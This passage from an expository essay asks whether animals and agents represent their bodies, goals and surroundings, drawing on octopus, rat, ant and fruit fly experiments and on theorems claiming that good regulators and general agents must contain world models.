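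Once the octopuses had learned either task, they could also do it with arms they hadn't used before. Gutnick concludes that the learning takes place in the brain, which then makes the result available to every arm. This is more likely than the arms passing the information directly to one another through the nerves that connect them, because part of the octopus brain specialises in learning and memory. Gutnick's explanation also means that what the octopuses learned about texture doesn't depend on one arm's movements, which is what one would expect of a representation.

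The maze experiments don't show that the brain controls everything the arm does, because the brain might supply only the texture to look for and leave the searching to the arm. Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues, in *Octopus Vulgaris Uses Proprioceptive and Tactile Information*, conclude that the arms can do a great deal independently but are also under "considerable central control".

### Searching out of sight

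Octopuses usually find food by putting their arms into holes they can't see into. In *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*, Gendreau, Boucaud and colleagues (2025) recreated this by hiding prey and other items under an opaque dome of rock with several openings. They filmed 14 octopuses in 117 trials and recorded 2,327 arm actions.

The octopuses put a front arm in first in about three-quarters of the trials, but after that they explored with all eight arms about equally. In nearly 90 per cent of trials, the number of arms inside at once peaked at three, four or five, while the others held on to the outside. After one arm had touched the item, the octopuses often brought in another. In 44 per cent of these 394 recruitments, the new arm was next to the previous one. An octopus choosing at random among its seven other arms would pick a neighbour about 29 per cent of the time.

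Nerves between neighbouring arms could explain why these arms tend to follow each other. The arms recruited from further away were usually close to an opening in the dome, so the octopus may just have used whichever arm was convenient. The pattern may therefore not reflect a plan for some arms to search while others hold on.

The searching also looks quite simple. In 94 per cent of approaches, the octopuses swept their arms around inside the dome, and the first arm touched the item straight away in only a third of trials. Gendreau and colleagues suggest that the arms' own nervous system may control this sweeping. An arm doesn't need a representation of a hidden crab to sweep around until it touches one. The octopuses' later behaviour is more informative, because they often went back to search the dome after they had taken the item out. They may have expected more food, or they may just keep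 searching any promising hole for a while.

### Predictions instead of commands

In a second proposal, Carls-Diamante uses *predictive processing* to try to explain how an octopus extends one arm without a body map. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals using a model of what causes them. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can reduce the error by revising the model, as in perception, or the animal can act to make the prediction come true.

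On this theory, the brain predicts how the body will feel once the movement has happened, rather than sending the muscles detailed instructions. If the predicted feeling is *p* and the actual feeling is *s*, the error is *p* − *s*, which activates the muscles until *s* matches *p*. The prediction therefore has the same function as the target value *g* in Rosenblueth and colleagues' account of feedback. It is a strange kind of prediction, because the animal is supposed to fulfil it rather than correct it, and so it is directive in much the same way as a goal.

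Suppose that an octopus sees a fish ahead and to the left. On Carls-Diamante's account, this is what happens next:

1. The brain forms an intention to catch the fish, which includes two predictions. One is a visual image of the front left arm reaching the fish. The other is the feeling of *an* arm reaching it, without specifying which.
2. The prediction about feeling goes to several arms. None of them is moving yet, so there is an error in each.
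3. The gate stays closed for every arm except the front left one, because only that arm's movement would also fulfil the visual prediction. Octopuses tend to use the arm that lies directly between the eye and the object, which gives this prediction extra weight.
4. The front left arm extends, and both errors shrink.

Carls-Diamante compares this division of control to a train whose driver unlocks all the doors, but each door opens only if a passenger presses its button. There is also evidence from humans that vision can take over when bodily feeling is missing. Ian Waterman lost all sense of his body's position below the neck and trained himself to control his movements by watching them.

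The account fits octopuses' preference for the arm in the line of sight. The gate is its weak point, and Carls-Diamante acknowledges that nobody knows where it is or how it uses visual signals. The visual prediction can identify the arm the octopus should use, but the account doesn't explain how the signal reaches that arm. In the train comparison, each button has a wire to its own door. The octopus needs some equivalent of that wire, so that an image of the front left arm opens the gate for that arm and not for the one behind it.

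The opaque mazes pose another problem because the octopus can't see the arm it is guiding. In Carls-Diamante's account, touch can also open the gate, and the arm in the maze is touching something. But then the brain, or the gate, needs some mechanism for identifying which arm a touch came from.

Whatever fills this gap could be much simpler than a full body map. Eight labels would be enough to distinguish the arms, with no detail about the hundreds of suckers on each. But the labels would still be information about the octopus's body, and using them to pick an arm would bring them closer to being a representation.

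The predictive processing account also uses representations. Carls-Diamante defines an intention as a psychological state whose content includes a goal, and the visual prediction is an image of something that hasn't happened yet. If the account is right, the octopus represents its goals without having a detailed map of its body.

### Does a missing map mean no representation?

A somatotopic map is only one way to store information about a body. An address book contains all your friends' addresses but lists them by name, so people on neighbouring pages may live in different countries. Similarly, a brain could have information about each arm without storing the information for neighbouring arms in neighbouring places. Stimulating a small area of such a brain might well activate neurons for several arms at once, so it could fail to move one arm alone even if the brain had separate information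 about each.

Zullo and colleagues' experiment therefore counts against a point-for-point map in the basal lobes, but not against every kind of representation of the arms. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* suggests that the octopus brain represents types of movement instead of body parts. Similarly, according to *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High*, longer stimulation of the motor cortex suggests that it contains maps of movements, which match the map of body parts only roughly. But the octopus seems to lack even an orderly map of movements. And if a brain state merely triggers a type of movement, calling that movement "represented" adds nothing.

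The octopus also has maps outside its brain. The nerve cord in each arm preserves the layout of every sucker, and this arrangement resembles a vertebrate's body map much more than anything in the basal lobes does. Olson and colleagues think it could help the cord direct a sucker towards something it has touched. If so, the arm would be using the correspondence between nerves and sucker to guide its behaviour, as theories of structural representation require, and it would be wrong to assume that only the brain represents.

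The best evidence that octopuses keep track of their bodies comes from an illusion. If you hide a person's hand, put a rubber hand in view and stroke both at the same time, the person often starts to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Cadete and Longo (2025), in *Body ownership*, describe how Kawashima and Ikeda tried this with octopuses. They placed a realistic fake arm above a real one, touched both in corresponding places at the same time, and then pinched the fake arm with tweezers. The octopus pulled back its real arm in 79 per cent of trials, and sometimes changed colour or fled.

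Octopuses pulled back the arm in at most 10 per cent of trials when the touches were out of time with each other, when there were no touches, or when the touches matched but the real arm was curved and the fake one straight. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith told New Scientist that the result suggests octopuses have "quite a rich body image" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, *Octopuses Fall for the Rubber Hand Illusion Just Like Humans*).

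Cadete and Longo consider the more cautious interpretation that the octopus has a sophisticated defence system but no experience of owning its arm. This interpretation raises doubt about consciousness but leaves the evidence for representation largely intact. To respond differently to a straight fake arm and a curved one, the octopus has to combine what it sees with information about how its own arm is bent. It can also be mistaken, since it pulls back an arm that nobody has pinched.

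## Which animal experiments point to inner maps and goals?

We can't tell from watching an octopus's arm whether the brain represents the result of a movement or merely triggers the movement. With rats, psychologists can use a better method, the devaluation test, to find out whether an animal meets Dickinson's desire criterion.

### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. When both groups were given the lever again, pressing it produced nothing. The first group pressed less than the control group.

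A rat that presses the lever less after its food has been spoiled must have retained the information that pressing brings this particular food, and combined it with what it has since learned about the food. If pressing were just a habit, it would be a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing. Food strengthens this link during training, but the link contains no information about the food, so spoiling the food shouldn't weaken it.

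The final test has to take place without food, because otherwise the rats could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty. In *Stimulus control of habits*, for example, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as the others while no pellets came, and pressed less only when pellets arrived again. The control group is also important, because illness might have made the rats less active in general. Both of Adams and Dickinson's groups had an aversion to some food, and the two aversions were about equally strong in later tests.

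Experimenters usually create the aversion by injecting rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, after they have eaten. The illness alone may not be enough to stop the rats wanting the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which a single illness didn't reduce lever pressing until the rats had tasted the sugar solution again. The rats seemed to find out that they disliked it only by drinking it. However, Robert Rescorla then found that rats pressed less even without tasting it again.

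Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close an action is to the food. In one session, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half the rats had the injection straight away. The others had it six hours later, too late to create an aversion. The next day, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less than the others but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action and had no effect on the second.

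The action nearest the food therefore seems to depend partly on a more automatic process, in which signs of food directly encourage or discourage whatever the rat does next. A drop in that action is weaker evidence of a represented goal than a drop in the first action, which fell only after the rats had experienced the outcome's new value.

Devaluation changes the value of the outcome but not the means of reaching it. Ward's test for a directive representation keeps the goal the same and changes what the animal must do to reach it. In 1930, Donald Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a flooded maze and then put in a floor so that they could wade. They still took the correct route, although their legs had to move quite differently. They must therefore have learned something other than a fixed series of muscle movements, possibly a series of turns.

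### When an action becomes a habit

In 1982, Adams reported that devaluing the reward had less effect on rats with more training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after they developed an aversion to the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Both groups had learned the same movement, but apparently only the first group was pressing to get the pellets.

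Dickinson argued in 1985 that rats form habits because they stop experiencing a link between how often they press and how much food they get, not because of the amount of training itself. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences getting more food when it presses more. Even a little training produced habits when the rate of reward was only weakly related to the rate of pressing.

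Researchers have had much less success producing habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which longer training failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also finds no effect of repetition, and notes that the effect doesn't always appear in animals either.

Continued responding also doesn't prove that a behaviour is a habit, because someone who has eaten a lot of crisps may still want another one. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that some apparent habits in people come from experiments that failed to make the reward unattractive. Experimenters can check this by measuring how much their subjects eat, as they do with rats. A drop in responding is good evidence that an animal represents the outcome, but continued responding can show that it lacks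 this representation only if the animal has stopped wanting the food.

### How a desert ant gets home

*Cataglyphis* ants search for dead insects on the salt pans of North Africa. They wander until they find one, then run almost straight back to a nest they can't see. They do this by *path integration*, which means continuously combining the direction and distance of their movements to keep track of where home is. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* reports foraging trips of up to 1,200 metres.

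Let the *home vector* (*x*, *y*) say how far the nest is to the east and north of the ant. It is (0, 0) when the ant sets out. Whenever the ant walks a distance *d* at an angle *θ*, measured anticlockwise from east, the vector changes to

(*x* − *d* cos *θ*, *y* − *d* sin *θ*).

Suppose an ant walks 60 metres east, 40 metres north and then 30 metres west:

| Movement | Home vector afterwards |
|---|---|
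| 60 m east | (−60, 0) |
| 40 m north | (−60, −40) |
| 30 m west | (−30, −40) |

The nest is now 30 metres to the west and 40 metres to the south. The straight distance is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres, although the ant has walked 130. An ant's brain needs some equivalent of this running total, though not necessarily in these coordinates. The ant gets its direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. It estimates distance in two ways, which *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes as adding up its strides and adding up the movement of the ground across its eyes.

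If you pick up the ant at this point and put it down 20 metres further east, it runs 30 metres west and 40 metres south as before. It stops 20 metres east of the nest and begins to search. Nothing at that spot looks or smells like a nest, so the ant must be relying on information it carried with it.

Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf changed the length of ants' strides in *The Ant Odometer* (2006). Ants walked 10 metres along a channel from their nest to food. The researchers then lengthened some ants' legs with stilts made of pig bristle, shortened the legs of others, and put them in a second channel to go home. If an ant takes *n* strides of length *s* on the way out and *n* strides of length *s*′ on the way back, it will cover *ns*′ instead of *ns*. The ants on stilts ran about 15 metres before they began to search, and those with shortened legs ran a little under 6. Both groups judged the distance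 correctly on later trips, when their legs were the same length on the way out and back.

The ant's home vector is one of the clearest cases of representation in a small animal. It corresponds to the position of the nest, guides the ant's behaviour, and is wrong when an experimenter moves the ant. The nest sends no signal that could guide the ant, so going home is a representation-hungry task.

An ant can usually get home by reversing the total of its earlier movements because that total corresponds to where the nest is, and selection presumably favoured the mechanism for that reason. An anti-representationalist could reply that the ant just has a counter connected to its legs, since we can predict where a displaced ant will stop from its earlier movements, without mentioning the nest. But this doesn't explain why reversing the total is useful to the ant.

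The home vector probably doesn't represent a goal, though. An ant updates it even while walking away from the nest, so the vector, like a map, doesn't make the ant go anywhere. Something else, such as finding food, makes the ant head home.

### A goal direction in the fly's brain

Experiments on fruit flies have found a signal that is more like a goal. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) held each fly's head in place while the fly walked on a floating ball. When the fly turned, a bright bar on the surrounding screen moved as a distant landmark like the sun would. Hungry flies in warm conditions often walk a long way in one direction relative to such a bar, and different flies choose different directions.

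The researchers recorded two groups of neurons with a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. One group, the *compass neurons* or EPG cells, contains a patch of activity that moves as the fly turns. The other group, the FC2 cells, contains a similar patch in another part of the brain. While a fly walks straight towards its goal, both patches stay fairly still, so the researchers cannot tell which represents the fly's present heading and which represents the direction it is trying to keep.

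To separate the two, the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds, as if someone had turned the fly. They analysed trials in which the fly later turned back to its old direction, because its goal had presumably stayed the same. In these trials, the patch in the compass neurons moved by about 90 degrees, while the patch in the FC2 cells did not measurably move on average.

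They then used a laser to activate FC2 cells in one of two places about half the structure's width apart. If position in this structure stands for direction, activating the two places should make a fly head in nearly opposite directions. Each fly tended to settle on one heading for each place, and the two headings differed by 166 degrees on average. The headings varied between flies because each fly's compass lines up with the bar differently.

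Hommel's complaint about circular reasoning somewhat weakens the evidence from the recordings, because the researchers inferred each fly's goal from its average heading. It weakens the evidence from the stimulation much less, because the researchers chose which cells to activate and the behaviour followed. The FC2 signal also seems to pass Ward's test. The same pattern of activity can make a fly turn left or right, depending on which way it is facing, but the turns leave it facing the same direction.

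### From goal to turn

Compass neurons and FC2 cells both connect to a third group, the PFL3 cells. There are 24 of them, and each one sends its output to the left or right side of the brain. Mussells Pires and colleagues modelled the firing rate of one cell as

*f*(cos(*H* − *H*<sub>pref</sub>) + *d* cos(*G* − *G*<sub>pref</sub>)),

where *H* is the fly's heading, *G* is its goal direction, and *H*<sub>pref</sub> and *G*<sub>pref</sub> are the heading and goal that excite the cell most. The number *d* sets the relative strength of the goal signal, and *f* converts the total input into a firing rate.

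The two sides of the brain receive shifted versions of the heading. Let *e* = *H* − *G*, so that *e* is positive when the fly is facing to the right of its goal. The right-hand cells are most active when *e* is about −70 degrees, and the left-hand cells when it is about +70. If we simplify each side's total activity to a cosine curve, the signal to turn right is

cos(*e* + 70°) − cos(*e* − 70°) = −2 sin 70° sin *e*.

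If a fly faces north-east and its goal is east, *e* is −45 degrees and the signal is about +1.3, so the fly turns right. The signal is zero when the fly faces its goal.

But it is also zero when the fly faces exactly the wrong way. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues point out in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (2024) that mechanical steering devices can get stuck in this position. Real flies turn quickly when facing away from their goal. A related group of cells, PFL2, is most active then, and activating these cells artificially made flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction. Any turn helps a fly facing the wrong way, because the PFL3 cells can then guide it.

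Mussells Pires and colleagues tested the PFL3 cells directly. Activating them on one side usually made the fly turn to that side, though in 8 per cent of trials it didn't. They also blew air at flies from one direction for 30 seconds, which made them face into the wind, then turned off the air and rotated the bar by 180 degrees. The flies typically turned back to where the wind had come from, and some remembered all six wind directions tested. Flies with roughly ten of their PFL3 cells silenced remembered about one fewer direction on average, close to what the model predicted.

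Flies with silenced compass neurons could still face into the wind while it was blowing, but didn't return to its direction afterwards. A fly that can feel the wind can face into it by turning towards the side it comes from, so it seems to need an inner sense of direction only when the wind has gone.

Someone who accepts all this could still say that the FC2 cells are no more a mental representation than the dial on a thermostat that controls both heating and cooling. The comparison is reasonable, since Westeinde and colleagues compare the circuit to a mechanical steering device. But someone else sets the thermostat's dial, whereas a fly can acquire a new direction from its own experience, which is closer to Rupert's condition that a mental representation should depend on a process such as learning.

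### How long a goal lasts, and what it is about

In Weisman, Mohren and colleagues' *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025), flies lived on floating balls with a drop of sugar solution as food. Of 81 flies, 26 survived for at least a week. Many kept walking in roughly the same direction for days, and one ended up the equivalent of 264 metres from where it started. When the researchers rotated a bar in the flies' view every hour, the flies repeatedly corrected for it. After 12 hours in darkness, they returned to their earlier direction.

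The FC2 cells may not store this memory. Mussells Pires and colleagues noticed that the activity patch sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged. The memory could instead be in the strength of the connections to these cells, in which case the cells only pass on the goal. Active FC2 cells suppress those further away, which may stop a fly from pursuing two directions at once. *How the fly holds a single goal* (2026) argues that this suppression scales activity across the whole group rather than selecting one winner.

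In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) found that flies also use FC2 cells to follow a smell. In darkness, flies walked along a virtual corridor of cider vinegar 50 millimetres wide, with only a steady wind to orient them. They repeatedly left the corridor and came back to its edge. Several seconds before a fly turned back, its FC2 activity began to point towards the edge. Silencing these cells made successful returns less common.

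When the researchers removed the corridor, the flies kept walking in the direction that used to lead back to it, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres. They didn't search around the place where they had last smelled vinegar, so they seem to have remembered a direction but no distance. This makes it hard to tell whether the FC2 signal represents where the smell is or which way the fly should go. Millikan calls states that both describe the world and direct action "pushmi-pullyu representations". While the flies were inside the corridor, the FC2 cells tracked the flies' current heading, so these cells don't always signal a goal.

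### One map or several separate memories?

The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that rats have a cognitive map that lets them work out new routes. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues had trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered 18 new ones. More than a third of the rats chose the path that led almost directly to where the food had been. To do this, they needed to know only the food's direction, which is much less than a map. There was also a lamp near the food, so they might have just headed for the light.

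New shortcuts are also weak evidence of a map because an animal can take one by path integration, as the desert ant does, or by recognising a familiar landmark from a new angle. Randolf Menzel and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations in honeybees. They caught bees that were about to fly home from a feeder, released them somewhere else and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. They then searched, and finally flew from many different places either straight to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive. Menzel and colleagues concluded in 2005 that bees have a map-like memory.

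Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner replied in *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (2011) with a simulated insect that had one memory for path integration and separate memories for landmarks. The path integration system tracked the insect's position, but the landmark memories had no access to it. Motivation and competition between the memories determined which one guided the insect. The simulated insect still produced much of the behaviour that had seemed to require a map, including shortcuts like those of the bees. Real bees may not work this way, but the simulation shows that these flights don't prove they have a unified map.

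Recent work on ants also suggests that they combine separate kinds of information. According to Wystrach, Le Moël and colleagues' *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories* (2026), ants remember views to the left and right of their route. Recognising one of these views indicates which way to turn, and this updates a goal direction that guides the ant, rather than moving its legs directly. Similarly, the robot in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* uses path integration to learn the direction and distance home from what it sees.

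Lacking a unified map would count against only one kind of representation. Cruse and Wehner's simulated insect has no map, but it has a home vector and several memories, and Wystrach and colleagues' ants have a goal direction.

### Morgan's canon and the digger wasp

Many of these disputes involve *Morgan's canon*, a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. It says that we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it. Morgan had a terrier that opened a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. He had seen it learn this by putting its head through the railings until it happened to lift the latch, but a visitor who hadn't seen that might have thought the dog understood latches.

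The canon is useful for behaviour like that of fruit fly larvae, which swing from side to side as they crawl. Cheng's *Cognition Beyond Representation* describes how they follow a smell. If turning right makes the smell weaker, the next swing to the left gets bigger. Cheng attributes this adjustment to representations in the central nervous system. But a direct link between a change in the smell and the size of the next swing could produce the same effect, much as *E. coli* adjusts how often it tumbles.

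The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that overlooking an ability is as much a mistake as inventing one, so we need a reason to worry more about one error than the other. Simon Fitzpatrick argues in *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008) that we should accept whichever explanation has the best evidence. It is also often unclear which explanation is simpler. We could explain a desert ant's return with a separate learned response for every place it might find food, but a single home vector is simpler and covers places where the ant has never found any. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't rule out a higher ability if we have independent evidence that the animal has it.

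Many writers saw the behaviour of the digger wasp *Sphex* as the best reason for caution about attributing inner maps or goals to insects. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres away during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre did this 40 times with one wasp, and it never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of mindless routine "sphexish", and Dennett often retold the story.

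In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer went back to the original reports. Fabre had also tested wasps from another group, which pulled the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Later observers found similar variation. Keijzer showed that the popular versions left this out, and suggested that the story survived because it offered a neat contrast between inflexible insects and intelligent people.

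Keijzer's correction doesn't show that digger wasps represent the goal of getting a cricket into the burrow, because a wasp that stops inspecting may just have a response that weakens with repetition. But the wasp that inspected its burrow 40 times isn't good evidence against a represented goal either, since it brought the cricket back to the entrance every time, from wherever Fabre had put it.

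## Must a competent agent contain a model of its world?

Experiments show that ants and flies carry information about where to go, but not that they need it. A desert ant might in principle find its nest some other way. Several theorists have tried to prove that anything good enough at reaching its goals must contain a model of its surroundings. This seems to conflict with machines such as Brooks's can-collecting robot, so the definition of "model" in these theorems matters.

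### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that both engineers and brains must build models. A *regulator* is anything that keeps outcomes under control despite disturbances. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird may come from any angle and in any wind, so the hunter's brain has to vary the aim to hit it.

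They measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes,

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulator is the one that makes it as low as possible.

In a greenhouse where each day is cold, mild or hot, a controller can heat, do nothing or cool. If it heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days, the greenhouse stays at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero. Suppose instead that on cold days it sometimes heats, giving 20 degrees, and sometimes does nothing, giving 10. One of these temperatures is at least as common as the other over the whole year. If the controller always chose the action that produces that temperature on cold days, the outcomes would vary less and the entropy would fall. The best controller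 therefore always produces the same temperature in the same weather.

Suppose two heaters both give 20 degrees. A controller that picks one at random would do just as well as one that always picks the same heater. Conant and Ashby admit that the random controller isn't a model in their sense, but call it "unnecessarily complex". Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. Its actions are therefore a function of the system's states, and this function is what they mean by a model.

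This is much weaker than the title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a function can be constant. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, a controller that does nothing is a perfect regulator, and doing nothing counts as a model of the weather. Low entropy also isn't the same as a good outcome, since a controller that kept the greenhouse at 45 degrees every day would get a perfect score.

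Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. With a few repairs, the theorem implies that the best regulator behaves *as if* it worked out the system's state from its inputs and then acted on the result. It doesn't follow that the regulator works out the state internally. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves a version for regulators with imperfect information.

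People still cite the title of the good regulator paper as if it stated what the paper proved. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that every good regulator must contain a model, and gives the thermostat's model of room temperature as an example. But *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

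Wentworth also asks what *would* force a regulator to have an inner model. Imagine a shop assistant who looks round the storeroom in the morning and serves customers in the afternoon. Wentworth gives four conditions:

- the assistant has to make the best possible decisions;
- some of the information arrives early, so the assistant has to remember it;
- remembering is costly, so the assistant keeps as little as possible;
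- the customers' requests are varied enough that any difference in what the assistant believes about the stock would matter to at least one of them.

Under these conditions, the assistant's memory must contain exactly the probability of each possible state of the storeroom, given what the assistant saw. This result depends mostly on the fourth condition. An assistant who sold only umbrellas could forget everything except the umbrellas. *E. coli* also keeps a record of its past surroundings, in its methyl groups, but it uses the record for only one thing.

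### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham published a related result in engineering, the internal model principle, in 1976. *The Internal Model Principle* explains that people often state it as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain "a dynamic model of its environment".

Suppose a room loses 10 units of heat an hour, and a heater supplies 5 units for every degree by which the room is too cold. The heater can replace the lost heat only if the room stays 2 degrees below its target. To remove this error, an engineer can add a second part whose output rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm. This output stops changing only when the error is zero, and it then equals the 10 units being lost. If someone opens a window and the loss rises to 15 units, the output settles at 15.

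The added part can cancel a constant loss because it can produce a constant output even when the error is zero. If the heat loss rose and fell in a regular daily wave, the controller would need a part that could produce a wave with the same period. This kind of model is more interesting than Conant and Ashby's because it constrains the controller's inner workings as well as its actions. The methyl groups in *E. coli* work much like the heater's added part.

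But the heater's "model" is a single quantity that matches the heat loss. It contains nothing about windows or weather, and it has only one effect. Whether it represents the heat loss is as debatable as whether the arms of the Watt governor represent the engine's speed.

*Distilling the Internal Model Principle* explains that Cai and Wonham's general version of the principle replaces the engineering equations with facts about sets and functions. A reader of *The Internal Model Principle* asked whether the theorem simply assumes its conclusion. The reply was that it more or less does, but that the assumptions are supposed to hold naturally whenever a controller works.

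Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both theorems define "internal model" so loosely that the term covers systems that don't use one, and that the theorems therefore provide no evidence that competent agents need internal models. According to Thobani, the definitions fail to require that a model make usable predictions that represent features of the target system.

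### A thermostat with beliefs

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that every good regulator has a model, even apparent counterexamples such as Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agent. They do so by changing what it means to have a model. On their account, an agent has a model if an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them.

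They describe an agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other in steps. The agent's state determines its action, which changes the environment. The environment then sends back a signal that changes the agent's state. The *good set* contains every combination of agent state and environment state that counts as success. A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. An agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

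Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Suppose that it has two states, on and off. Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the heating is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then gets one of three signals:

- "cold" at 20 degrees or below, which switches it on;
- "warm" at 24 degrees or above, which switches it off;
- "middle" in between, which leaves it as it is.

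If the thermostat starts at 20 degrees with the heating on, the room warms to 24, the heating goes off, the room cools to 20, and the heating comes on again. The combinations in this cycle, "on" with 20 to 23 degrees and "off" with 21 to 24, form a regulating set.

An observer can now say that the thermostat believes the temperature is between 20 and 23 whenever it is on, and between 21 and 24 whenever it is off. These beliefs change sensibly. When the thermostat is on, it heats the room, so it should expect the temperature to rise to between 21 and 24. If it then gets the signal "warm", it should conclude that the temperature is exactly 24. It switches off, and its new belief is only that the temperature is between 21 and 24. This belief is less precise than the signal allows, but it isn't wrong, and Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

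The same method works for any good regulator. For each state of the agent, the observer lists every environment state paired with it in the regulating set and calls that list the agent's belief. The system never leaves the regulating set, so the environment's next state is always on the list for the agent's next state, and the beliefs stay consistent. The regulating set lies within the good set, so the agent always "believes" that it is succeeding.

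But the thermostat has more than one regulating set, and each gives it different beliefs. The second column of temperatures below comes from the largest one:

| Thermostat's state | Belief, using the cycle | Belief, using the largest regulating set |
|---|---|---|
| On | 20 to 23 degrees | 19 to 24 degrees |
| Off | 21 to 24 degrees | 20 to 25 degrees |

If the thermostat starts in its "off" state in a room at 20 degrees, its belief is false under the first interpretation and true under the second. Nothing about the thermostat makes either interpretation the correct one. Virgo and colleagues accept this and say that the observer chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is and how to interpret it, which they compare to Dennett's intentional stance. They add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

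The model may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer must always attribute the same belief to it, however complicated its surroundings are. At the other extreme, a detective who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that depend closely on the evidence. Virgo and colleagues think that most interesting agents are somewhere in between, but they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. Without one, the theorem can't be used to tell an agent that represents its surroundings from one that doesn't, because it applies equally to both.

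### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether an AI system could become good at a wide range of tasks without learning how its world works. They tried to prove a result that doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation. They cite Brooks as the best-known advocate of doing without a model.

The agent's world has a fixed, finite set of states, and the agent always observes which state it is in. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a probability that never changes. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A *world model* is a set of estimates of these probabilities, with a limit on how wrong they can be.

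The agent receives its goal as an input. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step, or at some time in the future. A goal can also be a sequence of these, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from its goal and what has happened so far.

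The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its *failure rate*, *δ*, says how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve some goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. Theorem 1 assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*. Anyone who knows its policy can then work out each probability *p* in its world. The estimate *p̂* satisfies

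|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For an outcome with a true probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth *n* | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best one must encode quite accurate probabilities if it can perform that well on very long sequences. But it can still be ignorant of rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error in the encoded probability could be 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself.

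### How to read a probability off a choice

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens 70 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open *at most k* times. Or it can turn right, then push the door ten times and have it open *more than k* times. The robot's first turn shows which alternative it is going for.

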